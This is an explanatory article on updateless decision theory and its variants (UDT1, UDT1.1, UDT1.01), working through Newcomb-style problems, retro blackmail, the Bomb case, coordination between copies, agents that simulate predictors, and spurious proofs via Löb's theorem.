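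Rewriting himself never helps the causal reasoner and sometimes hurts him, so he doesn't do it. The copy reasons in the same way, and the researcher collects $100 million. If the causal reasoner were certain that the copy would not rewrite itself, he would pay up to $49 million to stop somebody else from rewriting him.

A causal reasoner couldn't solve this by rewriting itself earlier, either. Soares and Fallenstein show that it would rewrite itself to do well against forecasts that the rewrite can still influence, but would handle older forecasts as before. Its original code exists before any change it could make, so a forecast based on that code can be made before any rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that we can't build a causal reasoner and rely on it to correct its own decision theory.

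UDT1 doesn't need to rewrite itself, because the researcher's copy and the real agent run the same program. Soares and Fallenstein demonstrate this with a version of UDT that searches for proofs. It receives the agent's program, A, and a world program, E, in which the researcher runs A to make his forecast. For each possible outcome, from best to worst (losses of $0, $100 million and $150 million), it searches for a proof that some policy leads there. No proof exists that paying leads to a loss of $0, because the researcher would release the virus, but there is a proof that refusing does, so the search stops and returns "refuse".

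This defines the best policy but is not a practical method, because no computer can tell in general whether a proof exists. It also has a logical weakness. If one can prove that a program will never choose some policy, one can prove anything about what would happen if it did, since a contradiction implies everything. Applied to a program that always returns "low", the search might find a proof that "medium" leads to the best outcome. The search is safe from this when it evaluates itself, because if it found a proof that it would not return some policy, it would return that policy, and the proof would be false.

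### Choosing the worse option knowingly

All these verdicts are open to the objection that the agent knowingly chooses the worse option in its situation, for example by refusing to pay after the virus has been released or by leaving $1,000 behind when the other box is full.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a journal, makes the complaint against FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who will never be in such a position again. FDT may tell her to refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since she is already being blackmailed and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

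Schwarz's argument applies unchanged to UDT1, which, like FDT, still counts the worlds in which no threat arrives. A reader replied that FDT would pay $1 if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. That is true. By the cutoff above, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the agent refuses only when the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer this accurate is still possible, and he is right that his example needs nothing more.

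A case from the discussion under his post has the same structure as the transparent boxes, with smaller stakes. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she had worked out that he would return the $9 if asked, and that otherwise she would have paid him only $10. Fred already has the $20, and Alice can't take it from him. An updateless Fred still hands over $9, because the policy of returning the money leaves him with $11 and the policy of keeping it leaves him with $10. Without a million dollars at stake, it is harder to feel that Fred is being clever.

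Some of Schwarz's other criticisms depend more on the details of FDT. In one example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends that he have children. UDT1 recommends this only if the father's decision is a logical consequence of what S returns on the son's input. This condition is stronger than the one in Schwarz's example, because two people who share a theory may still differ in their inputs and in much of their code.

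### The Bomb case

MacAskill makes the complaint with an extreme case. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. The Left box contains a bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to forecast her choice. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the forecast was Right, and left the box empty if the forecast was Left. The predictor was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, and left a note saying that the forecast was Right and that the bomb was therefore in Left.

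Causal and evidential reasoners pay the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left and burning. This breaks his principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest payoff.

Whether UDT1 gives the same advice depends on what the simulated person saw, which the story doesn't specify. Suppose first that the simulated person saw an empty Left box. Then the forecast depends on what S returns on "no bomb", and S returns "Left", which is free. A bomb therefore appears in Left only if the predictor has made her one mistake. S's output on "bomb" matters only in that case, so UDT1 takes Right and lives.

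Now suppose the simulated person saw a bomb. If S returns "Right" on that input, the agent almost certainly loses $100. If it returns "Left", she has one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death and otherwise loses nothing. UDT1 returns "Left" unless she would give up more than $100 trillion trillion to avoid such a death. MacAskill's objection does apply to UDT1 on this reading.

The usual defence is that nearly everyone with this policy finds no bomb and saves $100. That is little comfort to someone who is looking at a bomb. A bolder defence is that she can't assume she is the real person. The same thoughts occur in the predictor's simulation, and if they lead her to choose Left, they almost certainly occur only there. A reader quoted this defence to Schwarz in connection with blackmail, and Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he chose could make him hypothetical.

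Selfishness is also a problem for the bolder defence. Someone who cares only about what happens to *her* can reason that if she is the simulation, her choice won't harm her, and if she is real, Left will kill her. She can conclude that she should take Right either way. UDT1 can't represent this attitude directly, because its utility function scores the histories of whole worlds and doesn't mark which person in them is "me". In effect, it requires her to care about the real person even if she is the simulation. That may be acceptable in a machine built to have such preferences, but many people are selfish in the way the formula leaves out. Even they would have reason to bind themselves to take Left before opening their eyes.

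### Judging acts or policies

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one counts. For example, suppose 100 people who would leave the $1,000 and 100 who would take it face the transparent boxes, and the predictor is right about exactly 99 people in each group. The first group gets $99,001,000 in total and the second gets $1,100,000. But among those who saw a full box, the 99 from the first group got $1,000,000 each, and the one from the second got $1,001,000.

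Schwarz prefers the second comparison, which looks at how well people do in a given situation, however they came to be in it. He grants that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test of a decision theory, though he admits he can't prove it isn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to narrow the dispute by comparing decision theories only on *fair* problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. A predictor who punishes people for following FDT is unfair by this standard, while Newcomb's predictor is fair because it responds only to how many boxes people take. Schwarz objects that a causal decision theorist would call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no exact definition of fairness. A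 game that punishes anyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would looks unfair to that agent, even though the game's rules refer only to actions.

MacAskill argues that the problem comes from not specifying what the theory evaluates. A theory can evaluate acts, characters, rules or decision procedures, and the best rule to adopt may sometimes require an act that is not the best one available. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares switch between these without saying so. This criticism applies less to Dai's formula, which is explicitly defined to score an output of S on a given input, judged from the prior. But the formula doesn't explain why that score should guide someone who is already facing the bomb.

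Schwarz proposes another way to get the benefits, without a new decision theory. For a world like ours, he would design a causal reasoner that cares about others and has some pride. An agent that would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit to him will refuse to pay, and blackmailers will avoid it. But such an agent must actually prefer ruin to submission, whereas UDT1 can refuse out of self-interest alone. Schwarz's agent would also still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which doesn't trouble him because he thinks such situations hardly ever arise.

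### Keeping a commitment

A causal reasoner would also advise the agent to commit to refusing the blackmailer and leaving the $1,000, if it could bind itself before the forecast was made. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if a commitment is worth making, it is also worth acting as though one had made it, without needing contracts or machinery.

This suggests a more modest reading of updateless choice, as a way of keeping commitments. The woman in front of the bomb takes Left because she would have committed to it beforehand, much as people keep a promise even after keeping it has become bad for them. She needn't believe that burning is good for her, or that she can change what a dead predictor did. On this reading, the dispute is partly about whether the word "rational" applies to her act or only to the commitment it follows from.

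Two disagreements remain after the change of wording. The woman never made a commitment, so a critic can say she has none to keep. And in retro blackmail, people who agree on keeping commitments can still disagree about which ones to make. A causal reasoner commits only with respect to forecasts that the commitment can influence, whereas UDT1 acts as though it had committed before anyone copied its code.

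## UDT1.1: choosing a whole policy at once

UDT1's formula compares outputs only for the one input that has arrived. But when Dai explained how UDT1 would handle a puzzle, he often talked as though it found the best policy first and then looked up the output for its input. He had assumed that if every run of the algorithm picked its best output, those outputs would together form the best policy. In February 2010 he posted a problem in which they don't.

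### Two numbered copies

Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and picks A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different letters and nothing otherwise.

A person might solve this by going in order, with copy 1 taking A and copy 2 taking B. Some of Dai's readers wondered why the problem was hard. He replied that he wanted an algorithm that would solve this problem and every other one it might face, and that he was asking whether reasoning about the link between the copies was enough.

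Copy 1 has to estimate what S returns on "2" if S returns A on "1". The program is the same but the input is different, so the two outputs may or may not match. Dai considers both possibilities:

- If they match, picking A leads to two As and picking B leads to two Bs. Both letters are worth nothing.
- If they differ, picking either letter earns $10 for each copy. Both letters are worth $20 to the pair.

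Either way, copy 1 has no reason to prefer one letter. The same is true for intermediate beliefs. If the mathematical intuition module gives a probability q that the letters differ, whichever one copy 1 picks, then both letters are worth 20 × q dollars. UDT1 therefore needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first letter in the alphabet. Copy 2 reasons the same way, so both copies take A and get nothing.

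### The repair

UDT1.1 sets its input aside and compares policies first. McAllister writes a policy as a mapping f from inputs to outputs. M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would have the histories E if the algorithm implemented f. The expected utility of a mapping is then

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over all possible E. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility and, on receiving X, returns f*(X). The search for f* makes no use of X, so the agent can do it once and look up every later answer.

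The two-copies problem has four mappings:

| Mapping | Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | A | A | $0 |
| f2 | B | B | $0 |
| f3 | A | B | $20 |
| f4 | B | A | $20 |

There is still a tie, and both copies still break it the same way, but they are now choosing between two mappings, f3 and f4, rather than two letters. If the rule is to take whichever comes first in the list, both choose f3, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

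UDT1.1 also makes the module's task easier. The module no longer has to estimate how one copy's letter bears on the other's, as it does under UDT1, because f3 already specifies both letters. It only has to work out the resulting payoff.

Dai called the fix straightforward for agents that share source code and preferences. He was more pessimistic about agents that don't, since reasoning about the links between agents' decisions had failed even for a single agent coordinating with itself.

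### Could a better mathematical intuition do the same job?

In a discussion with Dai and Nesov on LessWrong, McAllister argued that UDT1 could win this game without the repair. He gave it a module that makes these predictions:

| | If it returns A | If it returns B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Copy 2 returns B, total $20 | Copy 2 returns B, total $0 |
| Copy 2 | Copy 1 returns A, total $0 | Copy 1 returns A, total $20 |

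Copy 1 picks A, copy 2 picks B, and both predictions come true.

Nesov called this cheating. By choosing the module's predictions to suit, one could make a UDT1 agent take any action at all, including the worst one. McAllister answered with three conditions that he thought a module should meet in a problem this simple, none of which mentions the winning answer:

- It is certain what would follow from each output.
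- The agent gets the amount that the module predicted for the output it chose.
- If somebody tampered with one copy and changed its letter, the module's prediction for that letter would turn out to be right.

Under these conditions the copies can't lose. Suppose both returned A. By the second condition, the module gave copy 1 a value of $0 for A. By the third, it gave copy 1 a value of $20 for B, since copy 2 would still have returned A. Copy 1 would then have picked B, which contradicts the assumption that it returned A.

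Dai wasn't convinced that this answered Nesov. He argued that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two letters differently, and he could find nothing in UDT1 that did. Nesov thought the difference might come from inside the module, because its probabilities depend on what it can prove with limited resources, which needn't be the same for both letters. Nesov may be right, but the agent would then be relying on quirks of a component that nobody has built.

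McAllister's conditions also allow two modules, one for each way of winning, and both copies need to use the same one. He suggested that the programmer could choose between them with an alphabetical rule. This is much like UDT1.1's tie-break, except that the programmer applies it before the agent exists.

### Reaching an equilibrium and selecting one

McAllister's conditions require the copies' choices to form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can do better by switching alone. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, argues in the discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* that UDT1.1 lets agents reach equilibria that UDT1 can't, and that picking the best equilibrium is a separate matter. He gives two games, in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms with two numbered buttons each:

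- **Matching.** If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they get nothing.
- **Obeying.** An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100. If neither does, they get nothing.

The matching game has two equilibria, one better than the other, and the obeying game has only one.

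Slepnev has in mind versions of the theories that search for proofs. Given input X, UDT1 looks for a proof that the payoff will be a certain amount if every instance of it that receives X takes a certain action. In the matching game, Alice and Bob receive the same input, so UDT1 can prove that pressing button 2 yields $200. In the obeying game, Alice may be told "press 1" and Bob "press 2". Fixing what S returns on "press 1" doesn't determine what Bob does, so there is no easy proof of any particular payoff. But UDT1.1 can prove that the mapping "do as you are told" yields $500.

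A critic replied that UDT1 should obey anyway, unless it believes that obeying makes the other player less likely to obey. The exception is unnecessary because obeying always pays at least $100 and disobeying pays at most $100, so obeying is at least as good whatever the module predicts about Bob. UDT1 fails here only because it requires a proof of the exact payoff.

Slepnev gives another version of Dai's problem, without a tie, in which both copies prefer the same one of the two winning arrangements. For example, each could get $12 if copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B, and $10 for the reverse. The proof-searching UDT1 still gets stuck. With probabilities, copy 1 compares 12 × q with 10 × q and takes A, and copy 2 makes the same comparison and takes B. Slepnev accepted that the difference between the theories might become less clear when probabilities are used, but said that nobody could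 know without a formal account of mathematical intuition.

UDT1 can still go wrong when it uses probabilities, even without a tie. Suppose that in the matching game Alice's room is red and Bob's is blue, so their inputs differ, and that the module assigns probability 1 to the other player pressing button 1 regardless. Then button 1 is worth $100 and button 2 nothing, so both press button 1. The module's predictions are all correct and McAllister's conditions hold, but the players miss the $200 they would get under UDT1.1, which chooses the mapping that has them press button 2 in both rooms. In this case the repair does select an equilibrium, as the critic maintained.

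In *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, Jessica Taylor proves a general result of this kind for agents that act on their current observation alone. Roughly, a policy passes her local test if a causal reasoner who already follows it would be content with each of its actions. The best policy always passes, but some worse policies pass too.

Slepnev's main claim in the post is that if players share a utility function and all follow UDT, none of them can gain by switching alone, and they do as well on average as the game allows. He concluded that a player can adopt UDT without assuming that the others use it. A reader objected that UDT may not be the best choice if they don't. For instance, if Bob has settled on button 1, Alice loses by pressing 2. Slepnev agreed that it was better to say that a player is *justified in assuming* the others use UDT, though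 he remained unsure about the whole idea.

### When the repair matters

UDT1 already pays Omega in counterfactual mugging and refuses the blackmailer, so neither result depends on choosing a whole policy. Both come from judging an output by the original probabilities, without updating them. Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, remarked that he and others used to credit policy selection with many results that come from not updating alone.

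Choosing outputs one at a time is enough when the expected utility of a mapping is a sum with a separate term for each input. The best mapping then consists of the best output for each input. The urn problem is one example, because each prediction adds its own amount to the score. The mugging is also an example, because only the output on "heads" has any effect.

With two inputs and two outputs, if the total splits into separate terms, one for each input, the payoffs for AA and BB must add up to the same amount as those for AB and BA. In the two-copies problem, the first pair adds up to $0 and the second to $40, so the value of copy 1's letter depends on copy 2's, and choosing each letter separately may fail.

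Slepnev called FDT a downgrade from UDT because its published formula scores single outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares had said in a footnote that they preferred a version that chooses policies. They left it out to keep the exposition simple because, as far as they could tell, it mattered only in dilemmas with several agents. Slepnev said this was wrong, and told the same problem in three ways:

- Two people wake up in a red room and a blue room. Each presses A or B, and both get $100 if they press different buttons.
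- One person wakes up in the red room one day and the blue room the next, with no memory of the day before. She gets $100 if she presses different buttons on the two days.
- One person wakes up in one of the rooms. A predictor forecasts what she would have pressed in the other, and she gets $100 if that differs from what she presses.

Only the first story has two people, but the same policy wins in all three, for example choosing A in the red room and B in the blue room.

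Another participant proposed a problem with a predictor and no second player at all. The agent learns whether a variable O is 0 or 1, then answers 0 or 1. A predictor who knows the agent's code but not O forecasts the probability that it answers 1 in each case, p₀ when O is 0 and p₁ when O is 1. The agent's utility is

p₀ − 100 × (p₀ − p₁)²

An agent that doesn't randomise has four policies:

| Policy | p₀ | p₁ | Utility |
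|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer 1 only if O is 0 | 1 | 0 | −99 |
| Answer 1 only if O is 1 | 0 | 1 | −100 |

Suppose the agent always answers 0. Changing either answer alone would lower its payoff by at least 99, so an agent that considers each answer while holding the other fixed will change neither. An agent that compares whole policies will find that always answering 1 is better.

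Soares agreed that the claim about several agents was incorrect. He kept a weaker claim, that choosing policies matters only when winning requires something like several instances of the agent coordinating before any of them observes anything. This is hard to refute, because one can describe any problem that way if the best output for one input depends on the output for another. It also leaves the two of them no particular case to disagree about. FDT needs the repair in these problems, and the version its authors prefer includes it.

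### Decision trees

*Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2014) describes a setting in which UDT1.1 doesn't need a mysterious module. Game theorists call this setting a single-player extensive-form game, and it can be drawn as a tree. At each branching point, either the player chooses a branch or chance picks one with known probabilities. Each path ends in a utility.

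The player can't always tell which decision point he has reached. Points that look the same to him form an *information set*, and he has to follow the same rule at all of them. Information sets serve as the inputs, and a policy gives a choice for each one. Once the policy is fixed, multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the chance of reaching each ending, so M(f, E) can be calculated with ordinary arithmetic. The best policy is the one with the highest average utility.

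A game tree for the two-copies problem treats the copies as a single player who moves twice. Copy 1 moves first, and each letter it can choose leads to a decision point for copy 2. Copy 2 can't see copy 1's choice, so these two points form one information set. The four paths end in $0, $20, $20 and $0, and the solution is the same as UDT1.1's. The calculation doesn't require a probability that the agent is copy 1.

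Counterfactual mugging needs one decision point for the real request and another for Omega's simulation of it, both in the same information set. Paying at one therefore means paying at the other, which makes paying the best policy. cousin_it notes that some people are comfortable with this setup, while others feel it raises confusing questions about what counts as an observation.

In the comments, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant raised a difficulty about randomness. Suppose Omega doesn't number the copies, so both receive the same input but must still pick different letters. If the agent chooses a deterministic policy, even if it picks that policy at random, both copies follow it and lose. If each copy can toss its own coin, they win half the time. Slepnev's model allows separate coin tosses at each decision point. Garrabrant wasn't sure that real agents can do this, since a deterministic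 program gives the same output whenever it runs on the same input. McAllister's mappings are deterministic too, so UDT1.1 wins half the time only if "toss a coin" is one of the available outputs and the copies have separate coins.

The tree also isn't detailed enough to handle some problems about mathematical facts. For example, Omega might use a digit of pi instead of a coin, and the agent might be able to calculate the digit. One of the two branches is then mathematically impossible, and the model doesn't describe what would happen there. Similarly, Slepnev excludes problems in which the agent can simulate its predictor, because they depend entirely on logical uncertainty.

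### The number of policies

Even with a complete tree, UDT1.1 may have far too many policies to evaluate. The number of policies is the number of outputs raised to the power of the number of inputs. With two outputs, two inputs give 4 policies and ten inputs give 1,024.

An input contains all of the agent's memories, so there are usually many possible inputs. If an agent has two possible outputs and has received five bits of information, there are 32 possible inputs and more than four billion policies. With ten bits, there are 1,024 inputs and about 10³⁰⁸ policies. UDT1 would compare only the two outputs in either case. If nothing limits the length of the agent's memory, there are infinitely many policies, and McAllister pointed out that checking them one by one is not guaranteed to find the best.

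Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts on adapting the theory to agents with limited computing power, argues that no shortcut for finding the best policy works in general. An environment might reward exactly one policy and punish any departure from it, in any circumstance. Finding that policy would require searching through all policies, so progress depends on assuming something about the environment.

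Diffractor starts by assuming that an action in one situation has a fixed effect on the probability of what the agent observes in another, whatever it does elsewhere. For example, switching an action might always raise the probability of some observation by three percentage points. This greatly shortens the description of an environment, but it doesn't allow the agent to choose each action separately. In Diffractor's *Surprise Game*, the agent can take a safe 0.5 units of utility or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if the monster is prepared, and the probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability p that the agent fights. The average utility is

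0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 0.5625. Whether fighting is a good idea depends on how often the agent would fight anyway.

UDT1.01 therefore returns to choosing one action at a time, as UDT1 does, but gives the agent an estimate of its own overall policy. The agent takes whichever action would raise its expected utility if it took that action slightly more often. In the Surprise Game, it fights if its estimate of p is below 1/4 and plays safe otherwise. If it predicts itself well, its estimate settles near 1/4 and it fights about a quarter of the time.

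This method improves the policy in small steps, so it can stop at one that isn't the best. In the matching game with coloured rooms, let p be the estimated chance that the player in the other room presses button 2. Button 2 is worth 200 × p and button 1 is worth 100 × (1 − p). An agent whose estimate starts below one third presses button 1, which lowers the estimate further, so the agent has the same problem as UDT1.

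Diffractor accepts this risk and expects it to be small in practice, because an agent that can adjust its policy in very many situations should seldom get stuck with a bad one. Neural network training relies on a similar assumption and usually works, but that does not guarantee the same for policies. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but in December 2025 the series page listed only five.

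## When the agent can simulate its predictor

In the problems so far, the predictor could work out what the agent would do, but the agent could not do the same to the predictor. In April 2010 Gary Drescher, who also devised the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, proposed a case known as *agent simulates predictor*, in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) brought it from a small mailing list to LessWrong to show how more computing power can leave an agent worse off. Drescher commented there that Dai and others had already found a similar problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. He had simplified that problem into a choice between boxes.

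### A weak predictor and a strong agent

The boxes and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and one box is opaque. The predictor doesn't have the computing power to run the agent's code. She relies on a general understanding of the agent: she knows that it follows UDT1 and that it can simulate her completely. The agent reasons as follows:

1. It simulates the predictor and finds out what she forecast.
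2. The forecast is now a known fact. It has probability 1 if the agent returns "one box", and also if the agent returns "both boxes".
3. Whatever the forecast was, taking both boxes now pays $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both.

The predictor can follow this reasoning without running the simulation, because the agent takes both boxes whatever the simulation shows. She predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets $1,000.

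An agent too slow to simulate the predictor might have done better. It would have had to think about her in general terms, much as she thinks about the agent, and it might have concluded that she would foresee its choice and so taken one box for $1,000,000. Slepnev remarked that a human like himself can win this game while UDT can't, and that nobody yet fully understood the implications.

The problem is consistent, because the predictor forecasts that the agent will take both boxes and the agent does. One reader thought it contradicted itself, because the predictor foresees the agent's choice but the agent treats her forecast as independent of it. The reader did identify why the agent loses the million, which is that it treats the forecast as fixed even though the predictor made it by reasoning about the agent.

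### Seeing the forecast and calculating it

Why does UDT1 take the $1,000 when it has calculated what is in an opaque box, but leave the $1,000 behind when it can see a million dollars in a transparent one?

The two problems differ in how the agent gets the information. In the transparent case, "full" is part of the input X, and UDT1 never discards a world because of its input. In Drescher's problem, the input only describes the boxes, and the agent learns the forecast by reasoning in its mathematical intuition module. A powerful module runs the predictor's program and assigns probability 1 to the result. As Dai later put it, UDT1.1 is not updateless about *logical* facts, meaning those that follow from what the agent already knows.

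Choosing a whole policy doesn't help by itself. There is only one input, so the two policies are "return 'one box'" and "return 'both boxes'". The module calculates the forecast before UDT1.1 compares the policies, and two-boxing still comes out $1,000 ahead.

A reader of one of Slepnev's later posts suggested drawing the problem as a game tree in which the agent observes the forecast and then chooses. This gives the agent two possible inputs and four policies:

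| Policy | Chance of a "one box" forecast | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | 0 | $1,000 |
| Do what the forecast says | x | 1,000,000 × x + 1,000 × (1 − x) |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | y | 1,001,000 × y |

The problem doesn't specify x or y, because the last two policies give the predictor no clear answer to forecast. But always taking one box is best unless y is more than 1000/1001, so an agent that chose from this table would normally get the million.

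Slepnev replied that logical uncertainty had to be "tackled head on", not hidden in a diagram. The tree gives the right answer because whoever drew it decided to treat a calculated fact as an observation and to let the forecast vary with the policy. UDT1.1 has no rule for doing this. Its module would have to evaluate the policies as though it had not yet computed a forecast that it can compute, and Dai considers it an open problem how to do this without causing trouble elsewhere.

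### An agent that searches for proofs

Nobody has built the module, so it is hard to be sure what UDT would do here. Slepnev made the question more precise by replacing the module with a search for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein's proof search in retro blackmail, described earlier, is a version of his design.

In Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the world is a program that calls the agent and returns a payoff. The agent is also a program, and it can read the source code of both. It looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of this form:

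*If the agent returns action a, then the world returns payoff u.*

When the search ends, the agent takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. The version used for retro blackmail instead searches for proofs in order of payoff, starting with the highest, and acts on the first proof it finds.

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the same agent for the forecast and for the choice. The agent can therefore easily prove, without looking at its own code, that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000, so it takes one box. The statement about two-boxing is then true only because the agent doesn't two-box, and "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false.

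As with Soares and Fallenstein's search, if the axioms are consistent, the agent can't find a proof that it won't take some action, because it would respond by taking that action. Nor can the agent cause a contradiction by going through this argument itself and working out its choice in advance, as one reader wondered it might. The argument assumes that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

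Another reader showed why it would be risky to replace the proofs with probabilities. Suppose action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5, but the agent's mathematical intuition module gives 99 per cent probability to both "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent therefore takes action 2. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent doesn't take action 1. The module could thus assign high probability only to true statements and still lead the agent to the worse action.

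### Five dollars or ten

Proofs can mislead an agent in the same way. A *spurious proof* is a valid proof of a statement about an action that is true only because the agent doesn't take that action. The standard example is an agent that may take $5 or $10 and keeps what it takes. Consider this pair of statements:

- If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5.
- If the agent takes the $10, it gets $0.

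Suppose the agent first looks for a proof of the pair, and takes the $5 if it finds one. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s shows that such a proof exists, even though the second statement is absurd.

Löb's theorem says that a formal system can prove a statement of the form "if A is provable, then A" only when it can also prove A itself. As explained in the journal Inference, this is surprising because every statement of this form is true if the system's axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only truths.

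Let A be the pair of statements about the money. If A is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first statement is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second is true because it doesn't take the $10. So if A is provable, A is true, and the system can prove this implication from the agent's code. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves A. Given enough time, the agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

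*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes the mistake easier to see with a choice between coffee, worth 1, and death, worth −100. The rule is "if I can prove that I will choose death, choose death; otherwise drink coffee". By Löb's theorem, any agent that follows this rule chooses death. A proof that an agent will do something is a poor reason for the agent to do it. The agent that takes the $5 implicitly follows much the same rule in its search.

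The agent's choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. If it had first looked for a proof of the reverse pair, that taking the $10 pays $10 and taking the $5 pays nothing, the same argument would have led it to take the $10. Somebody else might also choose the order. In Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and follows its recommendation if it is valid. A malicious supplier can therefore give it a valid proof that recommends the bad action. According to Slepnev, Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies the problem in agents that have too much knowledge of themselves.

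An agent that searches from the highest payoff down avoids this problem. It first looks for a proof that some action leads to $10, quickly proves that taking the $10 does, and takes it. But a small change to the game makes this agent fail too. Taking the $5 still pays $5, and taking the $10 still pays $10 unless there is a proof that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. Assume that the agent can check every proof, however long.

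The agent now needs to prove that if it takes the $10, there is no proof that it won't. This is equivalent to "if there is a proof that the agent won't take the $10, then it won't", which has the form that Löb's theorem applies to. By that theorem, the system can prove this statement only if it can also prove that the agent won't take the $10. But the agent would then find the proof it needs and take the $10, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore can't prove the statement, and the agent settles for $5. Yet the exception could never have applied to an agent that took the $10, because a sound system can't prove that an agent won't do what it does.

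### Which system can trust the other

In 2015 the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire used agents of this kind to analyse Drescher's problem. The agents use proofs from two standard systems. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a set of axioms about the whole numbers, with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is much stronger and can serve as a foundation for nearly all of mathematics.

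ZFC can prove that PA is sound, but PA can't prove even that ZFC is consistent, let alone sound. Someone who reasons in ZFC can therefore trust conclusions reached in PA, but not the other way round.

LaVictoire's analysis rests on a lemma about programs that return one of two answers. Suppose ZFC has a short proof that such a program stops within a certain number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that the program returns the first answer if and only if PA proves that it does. "Short" means that the proof's length grows with the number of digits in the time limit, so the proof doesn't have to trace the program's run step by step.

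The "if" half holds because ZFC proves that every theorem of PA is true. For the other half, if the program returns the first answer, it does so after finitely many steps, so PA can prove the result by writing out each step. A reader pointed out that this record would be longer than LaVictoire had assumed, because each line has to describe the contents of the machine's memory. The reader still expected its length to grow at a manageable rate, and called the point unimportant.

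### The agent trusts the predictor

In the first case, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length. It looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. It takes the action in the first proof it finds, or both boxes if it finds none. The predictor searches PA proofs, and her search is long enough to retrace everything the agent does. She stops when she proves either that the agent takes one box or that it takes both. She fills the opaque box if she has proved that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

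1. By the lemma, ZFC proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does.
2. The predictor fills the box when she finds that PA proof. ZFC can therefore prove that the box is full if and only if the agent takes one box.
3. The agent looks for a way to get $1,001,000. By step 2, one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000. A proof that either led to $1,001,000 would imply that the agent doesn't take that action, but on finding the proof the agent would take it. ZFC would then be inconsistent. Assuming that it is consistent, the agent finds nothing.
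4. The agent looks for a way to get $1,000,000. There is no proof for two-boxing, for the same reason. There is one for one-boxing, by step 2, so the agent takes one box.
5. The agent's run was finite, so PA can prove its result. The predictor finds the proof and fills the box.

The agent proves that the forecast will match its choice, takes one box as soon as that justifies doing so, and gets $1,000,000. It never works out the forecast separately from its choice.

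### The agent simulates the predictor

The second case swaps the two search procedures. The predictor now searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length, and the agent searches PA proofs for long enough to retrace everything the predictor does. The agent considers the payoffs in the same order as before.

1. The lemma now applies to the predictor. ZFC proves that she fills the box if and only if PA proves that she does.
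2. Suppose she fills it. PA can prove this by retracing her search, and therefore proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. It doesn't prove that one-boxing does. The agent finds the proof in its first round of searching and takes both boxes.
3. Suppose she leaves it empty. PA can prove this too, and therefore proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000. It doesn't prove that anything leads to a higher payoff. The agent finds nothing in its first two rounds, and in the third it takes both boxes.
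4. The agent takes both boxes in either case. ZFC can go through steps 1 to 3 quickly, so the predictor finds a proof that the agent will take both.
5. She leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

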